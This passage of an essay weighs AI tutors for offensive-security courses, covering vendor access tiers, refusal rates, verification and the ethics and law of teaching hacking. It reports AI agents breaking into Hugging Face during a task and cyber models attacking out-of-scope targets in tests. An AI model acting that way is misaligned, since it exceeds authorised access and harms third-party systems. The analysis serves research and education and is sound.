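The difference between the first two rows is surprisingly small, given that Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing them would produce only five more answers per thousand requests like these. The filters catch more than five, but the model has also learned to refuse such requests itself, so it still refuses most of those the filters would have caught.

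OpenAI chose these requests to measure refusals on advanced offensive work, so the 1.5% completion rate doesn't apply to a hacking student's questions in general. Most questions in the Arizona State logs were about tasks such as fixing a program or carrying out a single step. Some of the test's subjects also come up in CTFs, so a student near the end of a course may ask similar questions. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, and a completed request didn't necessarily get a correct answer.

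A model that answers more requests is not always better at the work, either. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. A student who wants a thorough explanation might therefore learn more from Sol, even if both models would answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* differs from OpenAI's results, reporting that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the company's other models at every task.

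These figures also predate the GPT-6 models. By 30 November, OpenAI had reduced refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but kept the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, unless the user's organisation had Red. Individuals could apply only for Blue, although in August OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. Anyone planning a course around these rules should therefore check them again before term starts.

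The latest addition is GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI presents it as a model that finds exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a hard assignment and placed easy targets nearby that it had no permission to attack. Riley reports that, without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

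Students would benefit from an agent that stays in scope, since most people who had an agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment went out of scope at least once. But OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers, professionals who presumably know the limits of their permission better than students do.

### A student on a free plan

Suppose the student with the made-up web challenge uses a free chatbot account. They ask what kind of mistake could expose the hidden flag, then ask why their first attempt failed, and finally ask for a complete attack that retrieves the flag.

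Either company's model should answer the first question, which asks for an ordinary explanation. Both will probably answer the second too, particularly if the student includes the error message and the exercise description. They are most likely to refuse the third, because it would require them to write a working exploit. These are inferences from the companies' broad categories, since neither publishes a list of permitted homework questions.

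The student can't solve the problem by getting verified on a free plan, because both companies require a paid one. If the student pays, Anthropic will consider them for Defense Access, which it offers to individual researchers and bug bounty hunters. A student who has already reported real flaws might qualify, but one who has only done homework would have little security work to describe. Even Defense Access doesn't cover developing exploits.

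An adult student who passes OpenAI's checks could use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but would first have to turn on the Daybreak setting, which is off by default.

In a course like Arizona State's, students don't need a personal plan to use the tutor. SENSAI's own instructions also prohibit it from answering the third question. Giving hints requires less permission from the AI company than writing whole solutions, so strict safeguards should interfere less with tutoring than with cheating. But a hint still has to be specific enough to help, which may mean discussing the attack in detail on an advanced challenge.

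### A university course

A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation. An owner or administrator of the university's account has to submit the application, so a lecturer may need help from the IT department. Defense Access has no default limit on users, which would suit a class of 600 to 1,000.

By default, Anthropic's approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, which seems to include practice machines on a university's servers. The rules are much less clear about whether students count as members of the organisation. Anthropic says Defense Access is for security teams and other employees who regularly do security work, but students are not employees, nor are they quite customers.

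If Anthropic treats students as insiders, a university could give them a tutor with relaxed safeguards under its own approval. If it treats them as customers, the tutor becomes a product whose customers can prompt the model, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for such products. OpenAI bans giving Daybreak to "external users", so it also matters whether OpenAI counts students as external. The public learners on pwn.college seem to be external under either company's rules.

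Red Team Access would be unrealistic for a large class even if Anthropic accepted courses. It allows 75 users, all on the team named in the application, and requires background checks and devices the organisation controls. A small advanced seminar on university computers could perhaps meet those conditions, but a required course in which students work on their own laptops could not.

The teacher-run design of *EDUHints* might fit the rules better than SENSAI's, because only staff prompt the model. Staff are clearly part of the university, which owns the practice machines. Anthropic might still object to the university passing the results to students.

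OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A university that trains hundreds of future defenders each year could make a decent case on that criterion, though OpenAI doesn't mention education there.

### A company selling a tutor

A commercial training platform faces the clearest restrictions, because its learners are customers. Anthropic divides what an approved company can offer its customers into managed services and two kinds of product:

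- **Managed service.** The company's staff use the model and send the customer finished work that they have reviewed.
- **Constrained product.** Customers use something built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- **Unconstrained product.** This covers everything else, including any product in which customers can prompt the model.

A tutor is an unconstrained product because the learner types questions and reads the replies. In December, Anthropic was still not accepting applications for unconstrained products. It had not been accepting them for constrained products in October either, but by December it was considering those for Defense Access if the company applying let Anthropic retain data. A feature that checks a learner's repair of a flaw and returns a fixed category of feedback might qualify, though it would be closer to automatic marking than to tutoring.

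Anthropic also lets people link their own verified accounts to some third-party platforms that run on Claude. A training company could perhaps join that arrangement and ask each learner to apply. But every beginner would then have to pass the individual checks, and many would find it easier to open a general chatbot.

OpenAI already barred customer-facing products from Trusted Access in June, before it created Blue and Red, and the ban still applies. Companies that want to serve outsiders have to use its separate partner programme. TechRadar names Cloudflare and Cisco among the security companies that can build OpenAI's capabilities into their own products through it. A large training platform might also qualify, although teaching people to attack systems is a different business from protecting customers' networks.

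A company can still sell a tutor that runs on a generally available model with the standard safeguards, because the programmes restrict only the offer of relaxed safeguards to customers. This would explain how commercial tutors can exist even though their makers can't verify every learner. However, the standard safeguards are most likely to interfere with a platform's hardest courses.

### When the safeguards block legitimate work

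OpenAI admitted in August that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates across leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model meant for approved security researchers, still declined more than 40% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and some of those researchers complained.

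Riley reports that in July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, as saying that Hugging Face's responders were "unable to use frontier models during their incident". If so, safeguards meant to prevent attacks also hindered the response to this one. But Goller was an outside commentator, and his account doesn't establish which requests the models refused.

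All of these reports are about professionals. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the safeguards block students or the people who write CTF challenges. The closest evidence is from RAND's trial, in which half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query about a practice system.

Even a low error rate would affect most of a class. Students in the Arizona State study sent a median of 358 queries in a semester. If the safeguards wrongly blocked a hypothetical 1% of these at random, a typical student would be blocked three or four times and would have about a 97% chance of being blocked at least once. Real blocks would instead be concentrated in the later modules, on flaws in compiled programs, where students already complained that the tutor was least helpful.

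A tutor's design could also change the error rate. SENSAI sends the student's work with each question, so a harmless question about a missing bracket may arrive with half-finished attack code. But SENSAI also sends the exercise description, which might lead the model to treat the target as a practice machine. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Safeguards may hinder people who write challenges more than people who solve them. An author has to plant a flaw and then confirm that a working attack exists. This requires a complete exploit, which safeguards are most likely to block, while a student can learn from a hint.

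The companies answer these complaints mainly with verification. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false positives for approved work, and OpenAI tells approved users to contact support if a clearly defensive request is blocked. Neither measure helps an unverified student much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would help everyone, but the comparison covers all kinds of requests and gives no figure for security questions.

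According to the same overview, OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The overview doesn't explain how users get flagged. A student who spends every evening asking about exploits could plausibly be flagged and then get more refusals on the same coursework.

### What verification asks of a beginner

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks identity and requires a physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy. The key makes it much harder for a criminal who has stolen a password to use the owner's verified account. Identity checks also make it harder for banned users to come back under another name.

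These benefits are real, but they come with drawbacks for learners. OpenAI refuses anyone whose ID shows they are under 18, which rules out many of the school students who enter picoCTF, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Learners who meet every condition can still lose access through no fault of their own, as some individual Blue users did when OpenAI corrected an error in its verification process and asked them to apply again.

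Cost is also a barrier. SENSAI cost its operators about 72 cents per user, while a student seeking verification has to buy a subscription and, for OpenAI, a hardware key. Students on Anthropic's Pro plan also have to buy usage credits separately to use the Mythos models. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access. A nonprofit that teaches security could apply, but OpenAI doesn't list students among the groups it wants to subsidise.

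The loss of privacy is harder to judge. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. It would therefore have both a verified student's questions about attacks and the student's legal name. Universities can already link questions to names, as Arizona State does, but a university also knows which exercise it set that week, which an AI company reading the question later might not. Some students liked SENSAI because they felt less judged asking a machine, and they may ask fewer questions if they have to show a passport first.

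For most beginners, verification isn't worth the trouble. Early course modules involve Linux commands and small programs, which the standard safeguards should seldom block. Individual verification wouldn't help much with the hardest questions either, judging by the half-point difference Blue made in OpenAI's test. Advanced students, especially those under 18, have the best reason to feel shut out, because they are good enough to need exploit development but have no employer to apply for them.

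### Running an open-weight model instead

A university that can't get its course approved could run an open-weight model on its own servers. The university would need no application, identity check or hardware key, and students' questions could stay on campus. The developer's training might still make the model refuse some requests, but the developer couldn't screen each question or withdraw access halfway through the term.

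Until recently, the university would have had to accept much weaker help, but that is less true now. Judging by GLM-5.2's results on AISI's short tasks, a tutor built on that model could probably handle most exercises in an introductory course, though the tasks didn't test whether it could explain the exercises to a beginner.

Running such a model for a thousand students takes far more computing power than running *EDUHints*, which can run on a laptop-sized machine. The university could rent servers, which would again send data off campus, or choose a smaller model that makes more mistakes. It would also take over the AI company's job of watching for misuse. A company can compare behaviour across many accounts, while a university would have only its own logs and whatever filter its staff had time to build.

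Open-weight models also limit what the companies' restrictions can achieve, because criminals can download them. OpenAI wrote in February that many models with strong security skills would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight, and gave this as a reason to get its own tools to defenders first. If a company's safeguards block help with an introductory exercise, a criminal can probably get that help from GLM-5.2. The safeguards make more difference against long attacks on company networks, where the open-weight models tested in 2026 were still well behind the best closed ones.

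## Does the value of teaching outweigh the help to attackers?

Teachers and security companies argued about this long before AI tutors existed. In 2003, the University of Calgary announced an undergraduate course in which students would write computer viruses. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) called this "barking up the very wrong tree". John Aycock, the professor in charge, thought people who want to stop viruses should also be able to write them.

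According to eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, two groups of antivirus professionals objected that students could instead take apart existing viruses or write safe programs that show how an infection starts without being able to spread. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that none of his employees who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a virus. The university refused to drop the course but promised to vet the students, lock and staff the labs, and keep the machines off the internet. The response was warmer when it later added a course on spyware and spam, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. The head of one security company said he would rather hire engineers who already knew how such things worked.

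Calgary's precautions would be of little use for a public AI tutor, because there is no lab to lock and nobody has met the learners. The arguments have changed much less than the setting. People who favour open tutoring usually argue that defenders have to understand attacks, that the field needs more trained people, that most learners are honest, and that the material is public anyway.

### Do defenders have to learn attacks?

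In *Is Teaching Hacking in Academia Ethical?*, Gröbert, Kornau and Pimenidis argue that nobody can prove a real computer system of any size to be secure. Every such proof makes simplifying assumptions about the hardware and the people using it, any of which may be false. But a successful attack does prove that a system is insecure, and they conclude that attacking systems is the only workable way to test them.

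This is a good reason for some people to learn to attack. It doesn't show that everyone who defends a system has to, or that learning to attack makes a student better at defending. Gröbert and colleagues find the second claim plausible but admit that it "still waits for empirical proof".

*Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) tested whether students knew more after offensive teaching than after defensive teaching. The results favoured the offensive approach, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

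Others object to teaching hacking so early. Ramezanifarkhani (2023), in *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students*, compares hacking to surgery. Societies need surgeons, but medical schools don't teach surgery in the first years. She adds that many bachelor students will never need the skill. That is a reasonable objection to training every undergraduate as a penetration tester. It is weaker against an introductory course like Arizona State's, since a future programmer who has broken into a badly built website may build more secure ones. Showing this would require comparing the code these students write years later with that of students who never took the course.

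### Does the field need more people?

Le and colleagues begin their case for CTFs in schools by citing a global shortage of millions of security workers. Many people in the field don't believe such figures, which are common. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, put the worldwide gap at 4.8 million in 2024. *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros* (Bradbury, 2024) reports that this angered professionals who couldn't find work. In *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that an earlier estimate of 3.5 million vacancies "never made sense" to him, and quotes Ben Rothke's view that there is no shortage of security generalists or middle managers.

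Part of the dispute is about what "shortage" means. A company that needs ten security workers but has money for only six is four people short, even if it has filled all six jobs and has no vacancies. Training more students doesn't help such a company, because it can't pay them. In ISC2's 2024 survey, 39% of respondents blamed staff shortages on a lack of budget, which replaced a lack of talent as the most common reason, according to ASIS International.

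The cybersecurity workforce gap is also poorly measured. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), from a US government statistics agency, notes that earlier estimates used different methods and definitions. CFR's *Much Ado About Cyber Skills Shortage* criticizes ambiguous questionnaires and doubtful global totals, but accepts that some countries may have a real mismatch between supply and demand. In 2025, ISC2 declined for the first time to publish an estimate of the global gap, according to MeriTalk's *ISC2 report cyber experts say they need skills more than headcount*.

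The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* puts the country's annual shortfall of cyber security workers at 3,800, down from 11,100 two years earlier. About 9,100 people a year enter the field through degrees, private training and apprenticeships. In 2024, employers advertised an average of 2,698 core security jobs a month, and 17% of demand was for people with less than a year's experience. If that share applies to the core jobs, there are roughly 5,500 beginners' jobs a year for 9,100 newcomers. Some employers hire without advertising and one advertisement can fill several posts, so there may be more jobs per newcomer than this. Still, these figures provide little evidence of a shortage of beginners.

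More recent figures from elsewhere are no more encouraging for beginners. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from a US staffing firm, counts 26.4% fewer US security postings than in the same months of 2025. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports a study of the G7 countries in which senior roles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%. The two sources differ on whether the market is growing, but neither suggests that employers urgently need juniors.

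The case for deepening skills is stronger than the case for training more people. Three in ten British businesses lacked advanced skills such as penetration testing. In ISC2's 2025 survey of 16,029 professionals, 59% reported critical or significant skill needs. In a Cisco survey, cited by SC Media, on what employers struggle to find in junior candidates, 49% named hands-on experience with AI agents and 48% named technical depth. A tutor that teaches students in depth would help meet that need, but one that only helps more students collect flags would not, and it could leave some of them with offensive skills and no legal way to earn money from them.

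### Are most learners honest?

The value of teaching almost certainly outweighs the help to attackers. Pashel (2007) argued that students who learn hacking will use it for good far more often than for harm. In *The "Ethics" of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, Pike (2013) accepts that this may be an adequate answer to worries about society, but adds that the course also puts students at risk. He cites a survey which found that hackers understood how seriously illegal hacking could disrupt their lives, while college students did not. An honest student can therefore commit a crime through ignorance, or get drawn into one.

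*Pathways into Cyber Crime*, a 2017 assessment by Britain's National Crime Agency, examined how young people get drawn into cybercrime, relying partly on interviews with offenders. It found that many had started on forums for cheating at or modifying computer games, and that they often cared more about the challenge and impressing other members than about money. But interviews with offenders can't show how risky those forums are, because they leave out members who never offended. If 50 offenders started on a forum with 100,000 members, the other 99,950 may never have committed a crime.

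The same motives bring people to CTFs, which could either make the problem worse or provide a safer outlet. Pike favours the second view. He interviewed 206 security professionals at three conferences, and all of them wanted universities to teach ethical hacking. That is unsurprising given their profession, but their advice on keeping students out of trouble is more useful. At least 80 of them recommended each of four things: a supportive social group, competitions, recognition for good work, and challenges that keep pace with a student's skill.

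An AI tutor could help with the last of these by keeping stuck students from giving up, but it could also weaken the first. Pike thinks people adopt their group's view of which actions are acceptable. A student who asks the tutor every question may never join the club or chat server where other members would object to a bad idea. Wolff and colleagues similarly worried that students with their own AI would stop talking to their teachers.

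There is little evidence on what students do after such courses. In *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, Hynninen calls the claim that teaching hacking creates criminals "mostly anecdotal". Hynninen cites Pike as stating outright that hacking draws students towards crime, but Pike says only that "some believe" this, so the evidence apparently looks firmer in this debate than it is.

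*Ethical hacking in information security curricula* reports "potentially a high risk" of inappropriate and illegal behaviour after offensive labs. It draws on logs of students' malicious activity, which are better evidence than opinions. However, students who like attacking things may also be the ones who choose such courses, so the useful comparison would be with the logs of similar students who hadn't taken the labs. Both scanning the campus network out of curiosity and stealing data for money may also appear in a log as malicious, though scanning is much less serious.

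### What ethics teaching achieves

Most people on both sides recommend teaching ethics alongside the attacks. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, which reports the same risk from student logs, still strongly recommends offensive labs if teachers pair them with ethical practice. But a lecturer writing in Times Higher Education (*Should I be worried about where my cybersecurity students will end up?*) complains that ethics is not on the hacking syllabus at all, and that students officially get only a legal warning, mainly to protect the university from liability.

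It is unclear how much difference a better syllabus would make. Hynninen read 110 reflections that students had written at the end of an offensive security course. In 64, students described learning to defend systems, and in only four did they describe a practical hacking skill in a way that left the ethics unclear. Hynninen added questions about legal and illegal uses to the exercises in the course's final year, and thinks this may have led students to mention ethics more. But students wrote these reflections for their teacher, and a student can write thoughtfully about getting permission and still attack a system without it later.

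Le and colleagues want teachers to interrupt capture-the-flag exercises with ethical dilemmas, which would at least raise ethical questions while students are excited about an attack. Pike similarly argues that students need practice in making ethical decisions, because courses usually just tell them what they may and may not touch.

A course could measure behaviour directly by placing a harmless machine inside the practice network, marking it as out of scope, and giving a randomly chosen half of the class an ethics lesson before the exercise. The teachers would then count how many students in each half attacked the machine. Yu and colleagues already counted out-of-scope actions when they tested an agent, so the method is practical. The test would show only whether students respect permission during a course, but that is closer to the real concern than an essay is.

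### Is the material already public?

Doug Dagworthy, a manager at a small computer company, told eWeek in 2003 that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed. Antivirus groups drew the opposite conclusion from a similar fact, arguing that students had no reason to write new viruses because so many already existed.

But a person can have access to material without being able to use it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* describes beginners who have to navigate complicated tools, interpret unfamiliar output and coordinate several steps, and suggests that this may put some people off altogether. Le and colleagues make a similar point about skills that are hard to learn from textbooks, such as working out why an exploit failed.

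These arguments for tutors also undermine the claim that a tutor is harmless because the same material is already public. If a tutor gives students something that textbooks can't, it can give criminals the same thing.

A better argument for public AI tutors is that criminals can find other guides. General chatbots will explain most concepts, and criminal groups teach their own members. An honest beginner may have fewer options. In Austria, students at technical high schools often learn about networks and security in class, while others may not study the subject until university. A public tutor probably makes more difference to a student without those classes than to a criminal with experienced friends.

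### The case for restriction

A rare misuse can do far more harm than a typical lesson does good, so someone could accept all of this and still want to restrict tutors. Gröbert and colleagues, who support teaching hacking, say the possible results include leaks of private data and even bodily harm from failures of critical infrastructure. A beginner with a tutor is very unlikely to cause the worst of these. But the weakest targets include small clinics and charities, which can suffer badly from an attack that would do little harm to a bank.

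The second argument is that a patient AI tutor removes the obstacles that stop most beginners, and does so for everyone, including would-be attackers. Confusing tools and silent failures were never meant as a security measure, but they keep many people from making progress.

Whether it is dangerous for a tutor to remove these obstacles depends on whom they were stopping. If criminals are more persistent than students because they expect to make money, the obstacles mostly stop honest people, and a tutor would mostly help honest people continue. If would-be criminals are mainly impulsive teenagers who lose interest after an hour, the obstacles keep many of them from learning to attack, and a tutor would help them continue. The National Crime Agency's young offenders liked a challenge, so they don't fit either description neatly. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly students and would-be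 criminals give up.

The third argument is that an AI tutor can't check a learner's intentions. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) notes that answers useful for malicious hacking often look much like harmless ones. Teachers who meet their students have the same difficulty. *Ethical implications for teaching students to hack to combat cybercrime* (Al-Tawil, 2024) supports teaching students to hack, but reports as a main theme of the research that teachers can't evaluate students' intentions or supervise them after graduation.

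A tutor doesn't have to judge students' intentions if it only helps them attack a practice machine. SENSAI collects information only from the practice machine, and a designer could add a filter that blocks questions about anything else. Students could still use what they learned to attack a real machine later, but the tutor wouldn't guide the attack. This is a good reason to prefer a limited tutor to an unlimited one or a ban.

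### RAND's advice and the case for wide access

Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with getting started. They say AI companies "should prevent enabling new would-be attackers" while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. They want regulators to require developers to report how much their models might help attackers. They also want researchers to focus on the steps where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Their advice to companies that might become targets is mostly to keep fixing known flaws and to prepare for more persistent attackers.

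The advice to AI companies is hard to apply to a tutor, because a tutor's job is to get beginners started. If "would-be attackers" means people who have shown signs of malice, a tutor can comply by keeping logs and refusing suspicious requests. If it means anyone who might turn out to be malicious, it covers every beginner, and a tutor can comply only by not teaching them. Aguirre and colleagues presumably mean something closer to the first, since they don't recommend ending security education.

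The shortage of basic security skills is a much stronger argument for wide access to defensive AI help than for wide access to help with exploit development. The UK government found that 49% of businesses and 59% of charities lacked basic skills, such as setting up a firewall or detecting malware. Most of them will never hire a penetration tester, so if companies offered AI help only to verified professionals, it would go mainly to organisations that already have such staff. But a charity that needs help with its firewall doesn't need a tutor in offensive security.

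### What the law says about tools and help

Whether an attack is legal depends mainly on permission, but separate rules cover people who supply the tools.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data intending that someone use it for a hacking offence, or believing that someone is likely to. The rule about belief could worry a teacher with 1,000 students, who might well believe that one of them will misuse the material. Under guidance for prosecutors, they should consider, among other things, whether the item is widely used for legitimate purposes.

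Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals feared it would outlaw their ordinary tools. In a 2009 case brought by a university teacher and others, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program isn't covered merely because a criminal could use it.

The United States has no general federal ban on making or sharing hacking tools. Its main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access and trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud. People who knowingly help someone commit such a crime can also be guilty. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith.

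In all three countries, legality depends on the purpose of the tool or the state of mind of the person who supplies it, so a tutor for authorised exercises should usually be legal. No person reads a question before an AI tutor answers it, so it may be hard to establish what the operator believed at the time. This is easier to establish once staff have read the logs and seen a learner planning a crime, particularly if they let the tutor go on helping.

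### A break-even calculation

A simple model makes the comparison between benefit and harm explicit. Let *m* be the share of learners who are malicious and *u* the share of those whom the tutor makes newly capable of an attack. Let *B* be the average benefit per honest learner and *H* the average harm per newly capable attacker. Tutoring does more good than harm if

(1 − *m*) × *B* > *m* × *u* × *H*,

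which means that the harm cancels the benefit when *H*/*B* reaches (1 − *m*)/(*m* × *u*).

Suppose one learner in 1,000 is malicious and tutoring makes 18% of the malicious learners newly capable. The harm per newly capable attacker must then exceed 999/0.18, or 5,550 times the benefit per honest learner, to cancel the gain. If tutoring makes only 5% newly capable, the figure is about 20,000 times. The result is just as sensitive to the share of malicious learners:

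| Malicious learners | Break-even ratio if 18% become newly capable | Break-even ratio if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 550 | 1,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,550 | 19,980 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55,550 | 199,980 |

The harm from a crime can be thousands of times the benefit of a lesson, so even ratios this large may not be reassuring. If tutoring is worth $50 to an honest learner, the two ratios for one malicious learner in 1,000 correspond to about $278,000 and $1 million of harm per newly capable attacker. A serious ransomware attack can cost more than either amount, but *H* is an average that includes everyone who becomes capable and then does nothing, fails or gets caught.

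A few disasters can account for most of that average. Suppose 99 of every 100 newly capable attackers do no damage and the other does $50 million. The average is then $500,000, so tutoring does more harm than good at 18% and more good than harm at 5%. At 18%, a course that taught 20,000 people over ten years would produce between three and four newly capable attackers and have less than a 4% chance of producing a disastrous one. Its teachers would probably see no damage in their careers, even if courses like theirs did more harm than good overall. A university's clean record is therefore weak evidence that its tutor is worth the risk.

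Tutoring can also produce rare but large benefits. At the 5,550 ratio, its benefit equals its harm if it leads one honest learner in 5,550 to prevent as much harm as one newly capable attacker causes. That seems a modest requirement for a course that trains future defenders, provided they find jobs and would not have learned the same skills without the tutor.

None of the inputs is known. Malicious learners don't identify themselves, so nobody can count them, and nobody has tested how many people would become capable attackers with a tutor but not with a general chatbot. The 18% and 5% match the gains that RAND's novices and technical participants made with general chatbots on its easiest attack chain, and those gains weren't statistically significant. The benefit is also unclear, since students who used the tutor more had no measurable advantage in the comparison of grades at Arizona State.

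### What freely available agents change

Agents that anyone can install reduce the risk the tutor adds. A criminal who only wants access to a poorly protected system has little reason to study with a tutor for weeks if an agent can do the job in an hour. If this cut the share of malicious users whom the tutor makes newly capable from 18% to 1%, the break-even ratio would rise from 5,550 to 99,900.

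That would settle the matter only if the benefit stayed the same, but agents may reduce the benefit too. Students may skip the tutor and let an agent solve the exercise, and employers may hire fewer juniors to do work that agents can do. If the benefit also fell to an eighteenth of its earlier value, the answer would be the same as before.

The benefit seems likely to shrink less than the risk. Employers in the Cisco survey wanted juniors who had worked with agents and also had technical depth. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, most people who used an agent went out of scope, and noticing that requires understanding the attack. The risk won't disappear, though, because a criminal keeps what a tutor has taught him even if a company cuts off his access to its agent. That knowledge matters most for attacks on well-defended systems, where agents may still need a skilled person to direct them,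 but an introductory tutor would teach a beginner only a small part of the skill needed.
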